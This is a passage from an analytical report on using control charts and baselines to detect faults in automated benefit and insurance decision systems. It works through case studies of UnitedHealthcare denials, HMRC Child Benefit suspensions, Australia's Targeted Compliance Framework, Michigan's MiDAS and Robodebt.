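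Large faults are still easy to detect in this period, because a jump to 20 per cent would stand out against either estimate. To detect smaller ones, the agency could run the new software on several months of old cases before launch, without acting on the results. This would give a baseline from the first day, and reviewers could examine any case where the software and the original caseworker disagreed. However, the test wouldn't show how the software will handle live data feeds.

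### UnitedHealthcare's denials after hospital stays

UnitedHealthcare, like other Medicare Advantage insurers, is a private company that runs a public benefit. Its denials of post-acute care, which follows a hospital stay, are a good real example of a slow rise. The subcommittee's figures cover requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals:

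| Year | Requests a week | Share denied at first | Rise on previous year | Rise since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,000 | 8.7% | – | – |
| 2020 | 4,600 | 10.9% | 25% | 25% |
| 2021 | 5,900 | 16.3% | 50% | 87% |
| 2022 | 6,300 | 22.7% | 39% | 161% |

The subcommittee gives the total increase as 172 per cent, but the rates it reports work out to 161. The denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4 to 12.6 per cent. Over the same three years, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all types of care rose from 7.3 to 7.6 per cent, and that was the only figure the public could see.

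A weekly chart of post-acute denials with a baseline fixed in 2019 would have had an upper limit of about 9.9 per cent, and the 2020 average was already above that. Overdispersion would have widened the limits in practice, but even with limits five times as wide, the 2021 average would have been outside them. If the baseline had instead been a 12-week rolling average, it would have trailed the rise by about 0.7 points, so a chart with limits that wide would rarely have signalled. This reconstruction assumes a steady rise within each year, because only annual figures are public.

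Comparing insurers wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because UnitedHealthcare had a lower combined denial rate for post-acute requests than CVS or Humana in every year. The subcommittee's counts imply that CVS's rate rose from about 24 per cent in 2019 to 26 per cent in 2022, and Humana's from about 21 to 25 per cent. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports overall denial rates ranging from 2 to 25 per cent in 2025. An insurer's own past is therefore a better baseline than its competitors' current rates. Competitors' rates are still useful for ruling out shared causes. CVS's and Humana's rose by two and four points, so the pandemic or sicker patients probably don't explain UnitedHealthcare's rise of 14 points.

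The mix of facilities doesn't explain the rise in the denial rate, since skilled nursing made up about 84 per cent of UnitedHealthcare's requests in 2019 and 83 per cent in 2022. The subcommittee points to automation and to naviHealth, which UnitedHealthcare's parent company bought in May 2020 and which first managed these requests for a full year in 2022. But naviHealth can't account for the whole rise, because the denial rate for skilled nursing had already risen to 4.1 per cent in 2020, before the insurer announced in March 2021 that it was moving the work to naviHealth.

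UnitedHealthcare says that only human reviewers issue final denials and that naviHealth's algorithm didn't decide admissions. In 2021 the insurer tested another automated model that increased denials, and its staff attributed the increase to evidence "missed in the original review". A control chart can't show whether the earlier reviews were too lenient or the later ones too strict, because the denial rate would rise in either case. To find out, independent reviewers would have to read a random sample of files from 2019 and 2022.

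The appeal results suggest that many denials were wrong. In July 2026 two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare that it had reversed 99.7 per cent of appealed denials for skilled nursing. However, people appeal only a minority of denials, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may reverse a denial to keep the case from an independent reviewer, whose disagreement would hurt the plan's public quality rating.

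The senators also wrote that the effect on post-acute care had "if anything, intensified" across the large insurers. UnitedHealthcare's figures don't clearly support this. Its denial rate for skilled nursing was 12.9 per cent in June 2024, a difference of 0.3 points from 2022 that could easily be due to chance in a single month. Its rate fell from 71.4 to 66 per cent for rehabilitation hospitals, and from 83.7 per cent to the 71 per cent that MedCity News (2026) reports for long-term care hospitals. The June 2024 data predate the subcommittee's report of that October, so they can't show whether insurers changed their behaviour in response. The combined rate seems to have levelled off near its 2022 value, so a baseline drawn from recent years would now make it look normal.

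UnitedHealth published an audit of its coverage criteria in November 2026 and found few faults. Parduhn (2026) points out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the audit covered how the company writes its criteria but not how it applies them.

Better data may make outside monitoring possible. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, planned a voluntary pilot in 2026 and expects to require data on individual requests from all plans in 2027, according to *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* (Mulcahy, 2025). Plans would report each quarter's data about eight weeks after the quarter ends. Each record would include the service, the decision date and whether an outside contractor took part, so CMS could draw a weekly chart for each type of care and contractor. The draft fields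 for coverage decisions don't include whether an algorithm was involved. KFF doesn't expect the data to be available for several years.

The subcommittee proposed that CMS audit an insurer when its denial rate for one type of care rises by more than a fixed amount in a year. This rule uses a rolling baseline with a one-year window. If CMS had set the trigger at 60 per cent, UnitedHealthcare would never have reached it, although its denial rate more than doubled in three years. A second trigger, based on the total rise since a fixed year, would have flagged the insurer in 2021.

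### When to reset a baseline

An agency can't keep the same baseline for ever, because some changes are lawful and permanent. Before resetting it, the agency should document the cause of the change, its date and its expected effect. Suppose analysts predict that a lower income limit will add 1.2 points to a refusal rate of 10 per cent, and the rate then settles at 12. The new baseline should be 11.2 per cent until someone explains the other 0.8 points. If the agency simply adopts 12 per cent, the effect of any fault that began around the same time becomes part of the baseline.

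The documented cause must also justify the new rate. UnitedHealthcare could have recorded its change of contractor, with an accurate date, as the reason for the additional denials, but that wouldn't have shown that the denials were correct. A change in the law can justify a higher refusal rate. If the cause is a new supplier or software release, reviewers must first check a random sample of its decisions.

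As with a restart, someone outside the team that runs the system should approve each reset. In the slow rise described above, the CUSUM signals after about 20 weeks. If the team finds a plausible explanation and resets the baseline to the current rate, the chart takes about another 20 weeks to signal again. Repeating this would turn the fixed baseline into a rolling one, updated by hand. Over five such resets, the refusal rate would rise from 10 to 15 per cent in two years, with an approved explanation for every step.

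To make this visible, the agency should keep a second chart that it never resets. It would plot the same measure against the original baseline and mark each reset with the size of the change it was meant to cover. An outside reviewer could add up the documented effects once a year. If changes in the law account for two points of a five-point rise, the agency still has to explain the other three.

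Schuh and Canham-Chervak also advise resetting the limits after a lasting improvement, so that the chart stays sensitive to a return to the old rate. A lower rate of Army injuries is better, but a lower refusal rate may mean that the software has begun to approve claims it should refuse, or to close applications as withdrawn. An agency should therefore require the same evidence to reset the limits after a fall as after a rise.

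## HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions of 2025, charted week by week

Between August and October 2025, HMRC, the UK tax authority, stopped Child Benefit payments to 23,794 claimants because airline records suggested that they had left the country. It later cleared about 60 per cent of them. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives weekly figures for enquiries and phone calls, enough to draw a control chart that HMRC could have used at the time.

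HMRC told the auditors that its staff made each suspension by hand, following guidance, so the suspensions weren't strictly automated. But a computer match between benefit records and travel data selected the claimants, and staff put them all through the same process. A mistake in the design of that process could therefore affect thousands of people, as a miscoded rule could.

### From the pilot to the full launch

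In a pilot between March and December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and travel data suggested that 4,262 of them had been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The data had known weaknesses. They recorded intended journeys, including some that people cancelled at the last minute, and the match used only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned.

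Experienced staff therefore looked up each match in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, and dropped 527 people who still had jobs in the UK. Other checks removed 79 more. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 at once and asked them to prove they lived in the UK. It eventually found 61 per cent of them ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other Child Benefit checks.

HMRC had planned to use experienced tax credits staff for the full launch, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. It judged the PAYE check too complicated for them to carry out at the start. At a workshop in May 2025, officials moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension. They also brought in a 14-page letter with 73 questions to replace the existing one for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. HMRC's internal auditors later found that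 nobody had formally assessed the risks of these decisions.

The search period also changed, although nobody had decided to change it. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the Home Office match for the full launch covered the previous five years. HMRC discovered this only after the launch had begun. It told the National Audit Office that it hadn't noticed earlier because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot.

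A window five times as long should normally find more absences, and the auditors don't explain why the match rate stayed steady. The match rate was the wrong figure to rely on, because it can stay the same while the kinds of cases matched change. The dates of the absences would have been a better check. In the pilot, none could be much more than a year old, so a single match from 2022 would have revealed the wider window. Some matches also involved children born after the parent's supposed absence, and a count of those should always be zero.

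The share of matches removed by checks other than PAYE did rise, from 2 per cent in the pilot to 5 per cent of the 40,537 matches for the full launch. With so many matches, chance can't explain a difference that large. A chart of removals would have signalled that the matches had changed, but someone would still have had to find out how.

### Northern Ireland in the pilot

The travel data were a particular problem for claimants in Northern Ireland, because many fly home through Dublin and cross the land border, where the data don't record them. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), an HMRC director general said the pilot had probably examined only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem.

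The 140 cases could easily have been enough to reveal the problem. Across the whole pilot, HMRC cleared 46 per cent of the matches it investigated, either through PAYE or after an enquiry. For a group of 140, the upper three-sigma limit around that rate is about 59 per cent. In the full launch, HMRC cleared 744 of 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, or 90 per cent. If the pilot rate there was anywhere near that, a separate count for Northern Ireland would have clearly exceeded the limit. But the problem may have been milder in the pilot, which looked for absences over a shorter period.

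### Charting the calls

HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week until the middle of September 2025, then rapidly increased the number to more than 5,000. It counted calls from the claimants affected but had no target for customer experience. There were already arrangements for sharing weekly management information and feedback from compliance teams, according to the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) in *Child Benefit*.

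The chart below is a u-chart of calls per active enquiry, with Laney's correction for overdispersion. Its baseline is the five weeks from 11 August, excluding the first two weeks of the launch, when few claimants could have received a letter. In the baseline weeks, HMRC handled 489 calls, and the weekly numbers of active enquiries total 6,592. The centre line is therefore 489/6,592, or 7.42 calls per 100 active enquiries.

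In the week of 11 August there were 85 calls and 871 active enquiries, a rate of 9.76 per 100. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of √(0.0742/871), or 0.92 calls per 100, so that week was 2.5 standard deviations above the centre. The other four weeks were +2.2, −1.1, −3.7 and +0.9 standard deviations from it. The gaps between neighbouring weeks average 2.74 standard deviations, and dividing that average by 1.128 gives 2.43, the factor by which the limits from the ordinary formula have to be widened.

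With 8,668 active enquiries in the week of 29 September, the standard deviation expected from chance alone was 0.293 calls per 100. The upper limit was 7.42 + 3 × 0.293 × 2.43, or about 9.5, and the actual rate was 13.0.

| Week starting | Enquiries opened | Active enquiries | Calls handled | Calls per 100 active enquiries | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 9.8 | 14.1 |
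| 18 August | 300 | 1,107 | 102 | 9.2 | 13.4 |
| 25 August | 240 | 1,325 | 87 | 6.6 | 12.9 |
| 1 September | 229 | 1,534 | 74 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| 8 September | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8.0 | 12.1 |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4.3 | 11.0 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | **13.0** | 9.5 |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12,507 | 1,486 | **11.9** | 9.2 |
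| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | **12.8** | 8.9 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | **12.9** | 8.8 |
| 27 October | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | **16.0** | 8.8 |
| 3 November | 0 | 15,015 | 2,803 | **18.7** | 9.0 |

The chart signals in the week of 29 September, and every later week is also above the limit. HMRC realised in mid-October that it needed to act, and it stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. The last two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because by then HMRC had begun letting claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone, which gave them a new reason to call.

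### How far to trust the signal

Five weeks is far too short for a baseline. With only four gaps to average, the correction factor could easily be 40 per cent too high or too low. But the limit would reach 13.0 only if the factor were 6.4 instead of 2.43.

A more serious weakness is that Laney's limits become too narrow as volume grows, and active enquiries had increased fivefold in three weeks. A more cautious method separates chance variation from the rest. The baseline rates have a standard deviation of about 1.81 calls per 100, whereas chance alone would produce 0.77. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of √(1.81² − 0.77²), or about 1.63, which doesn't shrink with volume. The upper limit for the week of 29 September is then 7.42 + 3√(1.63² + 0.29²), or about 12.4.

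The 13.0 still only just exceeds this limit, and the following week's 11.9 does not. The run rule of two out of three points beyond two standard deviations would have signalled in that second week. A careful analyst might therefore have waited until 13 October to be sure, hardly earlier than HMRC noticed the problem without a chart.

The rapid increase in enquiries also distorts the call rate. People are probably more likely to ring soon after their payments stop than six weeks later. Enquiries opened in the current or previous week made up roughly 28 per cent of the active total in the week of 8 September and about 71 per cent three weeks later. The call rate would therefore have risen even if people at each stage were no more likely to ring than before. The same increase explains the dip in the week of 15 September, when HMRC added 1,438 enquiries before most of the claimants involved could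 have opened a letter.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had expected more calls as it scaled up. Dividing calls by active enquiries adjusts for the larger number of cases but not for the larger share of new ones.

Dividing instead by the enquiries opened in the previous two weeks gives 13 or 14 calls per 100 enquiries in each of the four weeks from 11 August. The rate jumped to 30 in the week of 8 September and stayed between 24 and 33 until the end of October. A chart with the first four weeks as its baseline would have signalled three weeks earlier, before the scale-up began. But a chart with the weeks from 8 to 22 September as its baseline would not have signalled on 29 September.

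The jump in early September could also be harmless, because many of the first claimants were reaching their one-month deadline to reply at about that time. Choosing the denominator now because it gives the best date would be relying on hindsight. The call figures support the claim that HMRC had reason to investigate between mid-September and early October, but they can't show which week, and they don't measure how many suspensions were wrong.

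HMRC also looked at total complaints about Child Benefit, which did not rise. But 6.9 million families received the benefit, so a problem affecting a few thousand of them was unlikely to show up in that total.

### What an earlier halt would have saved

HMRC had opened 9,564 enquiries by the end of the week of 29 September, and it opened another 14,606 before it stopped. About 370 of the later enquiries, opened at the end of October, did not involve an immediate suspension, so HMRC suspended payments to about 14,200 claimants after the chart's signal. If the mix of cases was the same throughout, about 8,700 of those claimants were eligible.

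Any agency would have needed some time to act after the week ended. If HMRC had spent the week of 6 October investigating and then stopped, it would have avoided about 10,200 suspensions, including about 6,200 of eligible people. It could have avoided about 5,600 of these without a chart, because they took place from 20 October onwards, after HMRC knew that something was wrong.

A halt would also have meant continuing to pay people who weren't entitled to the money. On the same assumption, they made up about 5,500 of the later cases. Child Benefit averages about £37 a week per family, so each week's delay would have cost roughly £200,000. The suspensions withheld more than that from 8,700 eligible families, about £320,000 a week in total, although HMRC cleared most of these families within a few weeks and paid them the arrears.

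HMRC could have avoided most of this conflict by making enquiries before stopping payments, as it did from March 2026. An extra month of payments to 5,500 ineligible claimants costs about £0.8 million. HMRC estimates that the launch saved £60 million, or about £6,450 for each ineligible claim it found. That is more than three years of average payments, so a month's delay would have reduced the saving only slightly.

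A small sample of files would have been more informative than the calls. When HMRC finally ran a simplified PAYE check on its open enquiries, the check cleared 5,327 claimants, or 22 per cent of everyone it had suspended. The equivalent check in the pilot had removed 13 per cent of matches. A random sample of 200 would have turned up about 44 people with UK jobs, compared with the 25 expected from the pilot's rate.

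HMRC could have taken that sample in the second week of September. By then it had opened 1,999 enquiries and closed only 244, so it knew very little about how the others would turn out. The next week it opened five times as many. Checking 200 files would have taken a few experienced staff away from other work, but the pilot had checked more than 4,000. *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* (Dunton, 2025) reports that the pilot had only 15 investigators.

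The PAYE check alone would not have prevented most of the harm. HMRC cleared another 8,829 claimants by other means, such as documents or a phone call. Some were self-employed or had no job, so they would not have appeared in payroll records.

### Why the early outcomes misled everyone

MPs and journalists wanted to know what share of the suspensions had been wrong. The figure changed several times, mainly because eligible cases closed sooner than ineligible ones. Eligible parents usually replied quickly to get their money back. People who had moved abroad often didn't reply, so HMRC had to wait for the deadline, which it had extended by four weeks, before ending their claims.

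By the end of December, HMRC had closed 93 per cent of the cases it would eventually find eligible but only 10 per cent of those it would find ineligible. The National Audit Office gives final totals, as of April 2026, of 14,156 eligible or cleared and 9,010 ineligible. HMRC had therefore closed about 13,165 eligible and 901 ineligible cases by the end of December, so 94 per cent of the suspensions in closed cases appeared wrong, compared with 61 per cent among all cases decided by April.

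HMRC's chief executive published corrected monthly figures that show the share changing (Marks, 2026). The last row of this table adds a calculated range for the final share, with one limit assuming that all the open cases turn out eligible and the other that they all turn out ineligible.

| End of month | October | November | December | January | February | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed eligible | 2,500 | 10,800 | 12,800 | 13,100 | 13,700 | 14,400 |
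| Found ineligible | 600 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 9,600 | 9,300 |
| Still open | 20,800 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 5,700 | 500 | 100 |
| Ineligible share of closed cases | 19% | 8% | 8% | 27% | 41% | 39% |
| Possible final share | 3–90% | 4–55% | 4–46% | 21–45% | 40–42% | 39% |

In December, the range of 4 to 46 per cent described what was known much better than the seemingly precise figure of 8 per cent. Comparing cases at the same age would not have solved this problem by itself, because the cases that closed early were mostly the eligible ones.

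The choice of denominator caused further confusion. In November the chair of the Treasury Committee said that HMRC had restored payments to 15 per cent of the people it had flagged. That figure was the number of payments restored so far divided by the number of all suspensions, so open cases counted as correct suspensions. Two months later, the same calculation gave 71 per cent. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* by Dunton (2026) reported this as almost three-quarters.

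On 13 January, HMRC's chief executive told the Treasury Committee that 17,048 claimants were eligible, 1,109 were not, and 5,600 cases were still open. The chair said that only 5 per cent had been fraudulent. The chief executive replied that the share would probably settle between 30 and 50 per cent, because most people with open cases had not responded.

He was right about the eventual share, but it didn't fit the numbers he had just given. Even if every open case had proved ineligible, the ineligible total would have been 6,709 out of 23,757, or 28 per cent. The mismatch was a sign that the counts were wrong. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), HMRC told the committee in March that, because of recording errors, the earlier figures had included cases that staff had assessed but never opened. The corrected count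 of eligible claimants at the end of December was 12,800, not 17,048.

*HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), a Public Accounts Committee inquiry page that invited evidence until July, still gives the older figure, that HMRC had reinstated payments in over 70 per cent of cases.

Outcomes can also change the other way, because claimants who lose can ask for a reconsideration. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025) reports HMRC's statement that nearly three-quarters of the pilot's enquiries had found non-compliance. Later reversals reduced that figure to 61 per cent. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* puts those reversals at about 14 per cent of the cases first found ineligible. It also cites an internal forecast that 64 per cent of the suspensions in the full launch would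 prove correct. For the full launch, reconsiderations had reduced the ineligible total from 9,600 to 9,300 by July 2026.

Even the final 61 per cent is only an approximate measure of wrongful suspensions. HMRC let some claimants confirm their eligibility over the phone without documents, and the National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence. The simplified PAYE check also favoured claimants. On the other hand, HMRC ended the claims of people who didn't reply, and some of them may have been eligible parents who never received the letter or couldn't cope with 73 questions. Checking a random sample of closed files could show how large these opposite errors are, but nobody has published such a check.

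### The capped restart

HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 under close supervision that it called "hypercare". It capped new enquiries at 50 a week and raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April. A separate team checked how staff had handled every case, and staff made follow-up calls to find out whether claimants understood the process.

The process was also less harmful. Staff checked PAYE before opening an enquiry, and the travel data now included ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC excluded people from Northern Ireland who had left through the Republic, as well as cases in which the child was born after the absence. Claimants had a month to reply before HMRC suspended payments and another month before it decided whether to end the claim. If the travel data were wrong, most eligible people would have to answer a letter but would not lose money.

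HMRC doubled the cap before the first set of outcomes could be complete. If a claimant ignored both letters, HMRC would not make a final decision until early May, about two weeks after the increase. This was a small risk at such low volumes, but it would have been larger at the pace of October 2025, when HMRC was opening more enquiries in a day than the new cap allowed in a month.

Marks reported in September that the supervised phase had ended and that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by 27 July. A limit of 100 a week would have allowed only about 1,800, so the weekly number must have risen well above 100 by the summer. HMRC had closed about 650 of the cases and found almost half of those claimants ineligible. Marks compared this with 39 per cent in the first launch and took it as a sign that the exercise was still finding significant numbers of ineligible claims.

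The comparison makes the new process look better than it is, because the 39 per cent includes the thousands of people whom the late PAYE check cleared. The new figure excludes such people because HMRC removes them before it opens an enquiry. Without the people cleared by PAYE, 51 per cent of the cases decided in the first launch (9,010 of 17,839) were ineligible. On that basis, the new process has so far selected cases no better than the old one did among people without payroll records to clear them.

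That may change as more cases close. Only 16 per cent of the new enquiries had finished by late July, and if eligible people are again the quickest to reply, the final ineligible share will be higher than the early share. Checking this would require HMRC to publish results for everyone whose enquiry opened in a given month, once nearly all of those cases had closed.

HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million it forecast for the five years to 2030. To recover some of the difference, it proposes to lengthen the period in which it looks for absences, this time deliberately. It says it will exclude absences that began before the claimant's award and avoid investigating anyone twice for the same trip. People have had more time to come home from older absences. Before it raises the number of enquiries again, HMRC should therefore record how long ago each absence took place and compare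 the share of claimants found eligible in cases with old and recent absences.

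## Errors that are constant from the start

A control chart compares a process with its own past, so it can't detect an error that has always been there. This is the method's main limit, and it matters a great deal in public administration because some of the best-known failures of automated systems began the day the system launched or the day the law changed.

### Control limits and specification limits

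Control limits come from a process's own past figures, whereas specification limits come from outside the process and mark what is acceptable. Suppose a customer orders bolts between 9.9 and 10.1 millimetres wide, and a machine makes them at 10.3 millimetres with hardly any variation. Its control limits might be 10.27 and 10.33 millimetres, so the chart never signals even though every bolt is too wide for the order.

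For a benefits agency, the law sets the specification. Suppose software refuses 10 per cent of 1,000 claims a week when, on a correct reading of the law, it should refuse 7 per cent. The control limits, centred on 10 per cent, are 7.15 and 12.85 per cent, so the faulty system's refusal rate stays well within them. If someone repaired the fault, the rate would fall to 7 per cent and the chart would signal in more than half of the following weeks.

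The law sets out who qualifies, not how many people should, so an analyst can't draw a legal limit on a chart of refusals. The agency has to measure errors instead. For some errors, such as a slightly wrong estimate of income, it must choose a rate it will tolerate. Other requirements apply to every decision. If the law requires an official to consider a person's circumstances before stopping a payment, the acceptable number of decisions without that step is zero.

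### A law that changed and software that didn't

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in July 2018, penalises unemployed people who miss required tasks such as job searches and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia applies the penalties. Someone who has collected five "demerits" and been judged capable of meeting the requirements enters a "penalty zone". There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

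Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose these penalties. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official who had rejected someone's excuse also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response. The software didn't change, and still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a third failure without a reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that this was unlawful and that it affected 964 people before DEWR stopped it in July 2024, an average of about 36 a month.

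DEWR's published figures allow a rough reconstruction of the chart. The *Targeted Compliance Framework Public Data Report* for the second half of 2021 gives the number of third penalties shortly before the law changed, and the report for the first half of that year gives a much lower number. The last row below is an upper limit calculated from the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) report *Analysis of Targeted Compliance Framework Data Q1 2024* (2024), and covers only the main employment programme.

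| Period | Third-penalty cancellations | Average a month |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2021 | 78 | 13 |
| July–December 2021 | 911 | 152 |
| April 2022–July 2024 | 964 people | 36 |
| January–March 2024 | At most about 114 | 38 |

If cancellations had run at a steady 36 a month, the control limits would have been 18 and 54, and the chart would have shown no signal for more than two years. The actual monthly numbers probably varied more. The government had lifted requirements during Covid-19 lockdowns, which helps explain the low figure for early 2021. In July 2022 it launched a new programme, and DEWR notes that everyone who transferred to it started again with no demerits and that enforcement was light for the first few months. If cancellations continued at the late 2021 rate until the launch, about 415 of the 964 took place in the first 12 weeks after the law changed.

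With a baseline from late 2021, the chart would have signalled a large fall in cancellations in the second half of 2022, which an analyst would have correctly attributed to the new programme. Cancellations would then have risen as people collected demerits again. Neither change was related to the legal error. The clearest signal connected with the error would have come when DEWR halted the cancellations and the count dropped to zero.

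A chart of all adverse decisions would have been even less useful, because the framework suspended payments 930,038 times in the second half of 2021, or about 1,000 suspensions for every third-penalty cancellation.

### Why the quality checks missed it

Both agencies had quality checks, but they relied on the same mistaken reading of the law as the software. DEWR tested whether its code matched its business rules, which nobody had changed. Services Australia had a system for finding decisions that legislation didn't support, but the Ombudsman thought it unlikely to have caught these errors, because the agency assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

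The misunderstanding began while DEWR was preparing the amendment. Its policy team thought the lawyers knew that the software cancelled payments automatically, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording required. In April 2021 Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to discuss the draft. DEWR replied that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them. The Ombudsman saw no record of further questions.

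External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice on it, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning. At the average rate, about 350 people lost their payments in that time, though the number would be lower if many of the 964 cancellations came in the first few weeks. DEWR made no public announcement, but disclosed the pause in November in a note to its *TCF Public Data* (2024).

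After the July pause, the software cancelled the payments of another 45 people under a different provision, which applies to people who don't get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. DEWR paused that provision on 24 September. At about the same time, it discovered that the software had been counting the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two days too few. DEWR could have found this error at any time by counting the payments cancelled less than 28 days after the correct notice, a number that should always be zero.

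Two other software errors dated from the framework's launch in 2018. One kept people in the penalty zone for too long, and DEWR took nearly two years to find it, then more than three years to fix it. The other put 88 people in the penalty zone before anyone had finished assessing whether they could meet the requirements, and DEWR took almost six years to find it.

Some steady rates look bad even without a legal analysis. When an employment services provider reports a missed appointment, the software automatically warns the person that their payment will stop in two days. ACOSS calculates that only 26 per cent of these warnings in early 2024 led to a demerit once someone had reviewed the evidence. If the figure were 26 per cent every quarter, a control chart would not flag it. Someone would still have to decide whether it was acceptable to threaten about four people with a stopped payment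 for each one penalised, though DEWR could argue that a warning is only a request for an explanation.

In a second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Ombudsman recommended that DEWR monitor data trends in providers' decisions. Such monitoring should help find a provider that behaves differently from the others, but it wouldn't reveal an error that affects everyone equally.

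DEWR resumed two parts of the Targeted Compliance Framework on 26 October 2026: cancellations for people who don't get back in touch, and suspensions for refusing suitable work. According to DEWR, a new assurance team will oversee the system. Third-penalty cancellations remain paused. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's secretary, Duggan, expects them to return in the first quarter of 2027, with a person involved in the decision. According to DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the department also planned to send invitations to claim compensation in batches from October.

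### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could find that a claimant had committed fraud and impose a penalty without human involvement. The agency stopped these fully automated findings in August 2015. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the system falsely accused at least 20,000 people.

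The 93 per cent seems to come from the cases that the agency reviewed first, in 2016. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who hadn't appealed:

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

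These percentages imply about 44,000 reversals, or 70 per cent of the cases reviewed. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. It said that in most reversed cases the person had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The 85 per cent is therefore the share of fraud findings that were wrong, and the share of people who owed nothing was much smaller.

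A chart begun at launch would have had no period of correct decisions to use as a baseline. Including the 4,955 cases that ended in an appeal, the agency made about 700 fraud findings a week. If the findings were spread evenly, the control limits would have been about 620 and 780, and the chart would have shown a stable process. A chart of appeals would have started with little data, because only 7 per cent of findings went through an appeal.

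A baseline from the old computer system might have worked better. If that system had produced fewer than about 625 fraud findings a week, an average week under MiDAS would have been above the upper limit. But the agency could easily have attributed the high count to the old cases, from as far back as 2007, that MiDAS was also working through.

The appeal judges could identify software errors from individual cases, without a baseline. In April 2014, one judge threw out a fraud finding that he attributed to "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", and in July another wrote that MiDAS couldn't read information the agency already held. The agency continued to make fully automated findings for 15 months after the April decision. Assuming an even pace, it made about 28,000 in that time and later reversed about 23,500 of them. An agency should treat a single ruling that blames its software as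 a reason to search for similar cases, whatever the overturn rate.

### Robodebt's planned increase

Robodebt, officially the Online Compliance Intervention, compared the earnings people had reported to Australia's benefits agency with annual figures from the tax office. If someone didn't supply fortnightly figures, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the period of employment. Suppose a person earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, but the tax record showed employment for the whole year. The software would assume an income of $1,000 every fortnight and calculate a debt for the months without work.

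Under the manual process, the agency had investigated about 20,000 cases a year, or 385 a week, so the upper control limit for a weekly count would have been about 443. By late 2016 it was sending around 20,000 letters a week, according to an Australian Senate committee report. A volume chart would have signalled at once. However, the government had planned the increase and expected to save $1.7 billion from it over five years, so officials would have attributed the signal to the plan and reset the baseline.

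*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reported the Ombudsman's first investigation. The Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about the scheme between November 2016 and January 2017, about one for every 1,000 letters. The number of times the public contacted the office about the benefits agency as a whole rose from 835 in July to 1,563 in January. That increase would have been far outside the control limits for a simple count, but the number of letters, the publicity or unclear instructions could have explained it as easily as wrong debts.

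Individual cases revealed more. In five cases that Glenn describes, staff reassessed debts totalling $16,211 and reduced them to $1,210. Two of the five people owed nothing. The Senate committee heard of a $7,000 debt that also fell to zero. These people had complained, so their cases don't show how common such errors were. The department, which sent debt notices under the scheme to 126,571 people in 2016, had never estimated how many debts were too high or too low.

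The most misleading figure was the share of people found to have no debt after they explained the discrepancy. It was about 20 per cent, compared with 17 to 26 per cent under the manual process. Glenn wrote that a significantly higher figure would have been a concern, but that the new system seemed consistent with the old one. An analyst using a control chart with the old baseline would reach the same conclusion and miss the problem. The 20 per cent didn't include someone who couldn't find old payslips and received a debt based on averaged income, or someone who owed $332 and was asked for $2,203.

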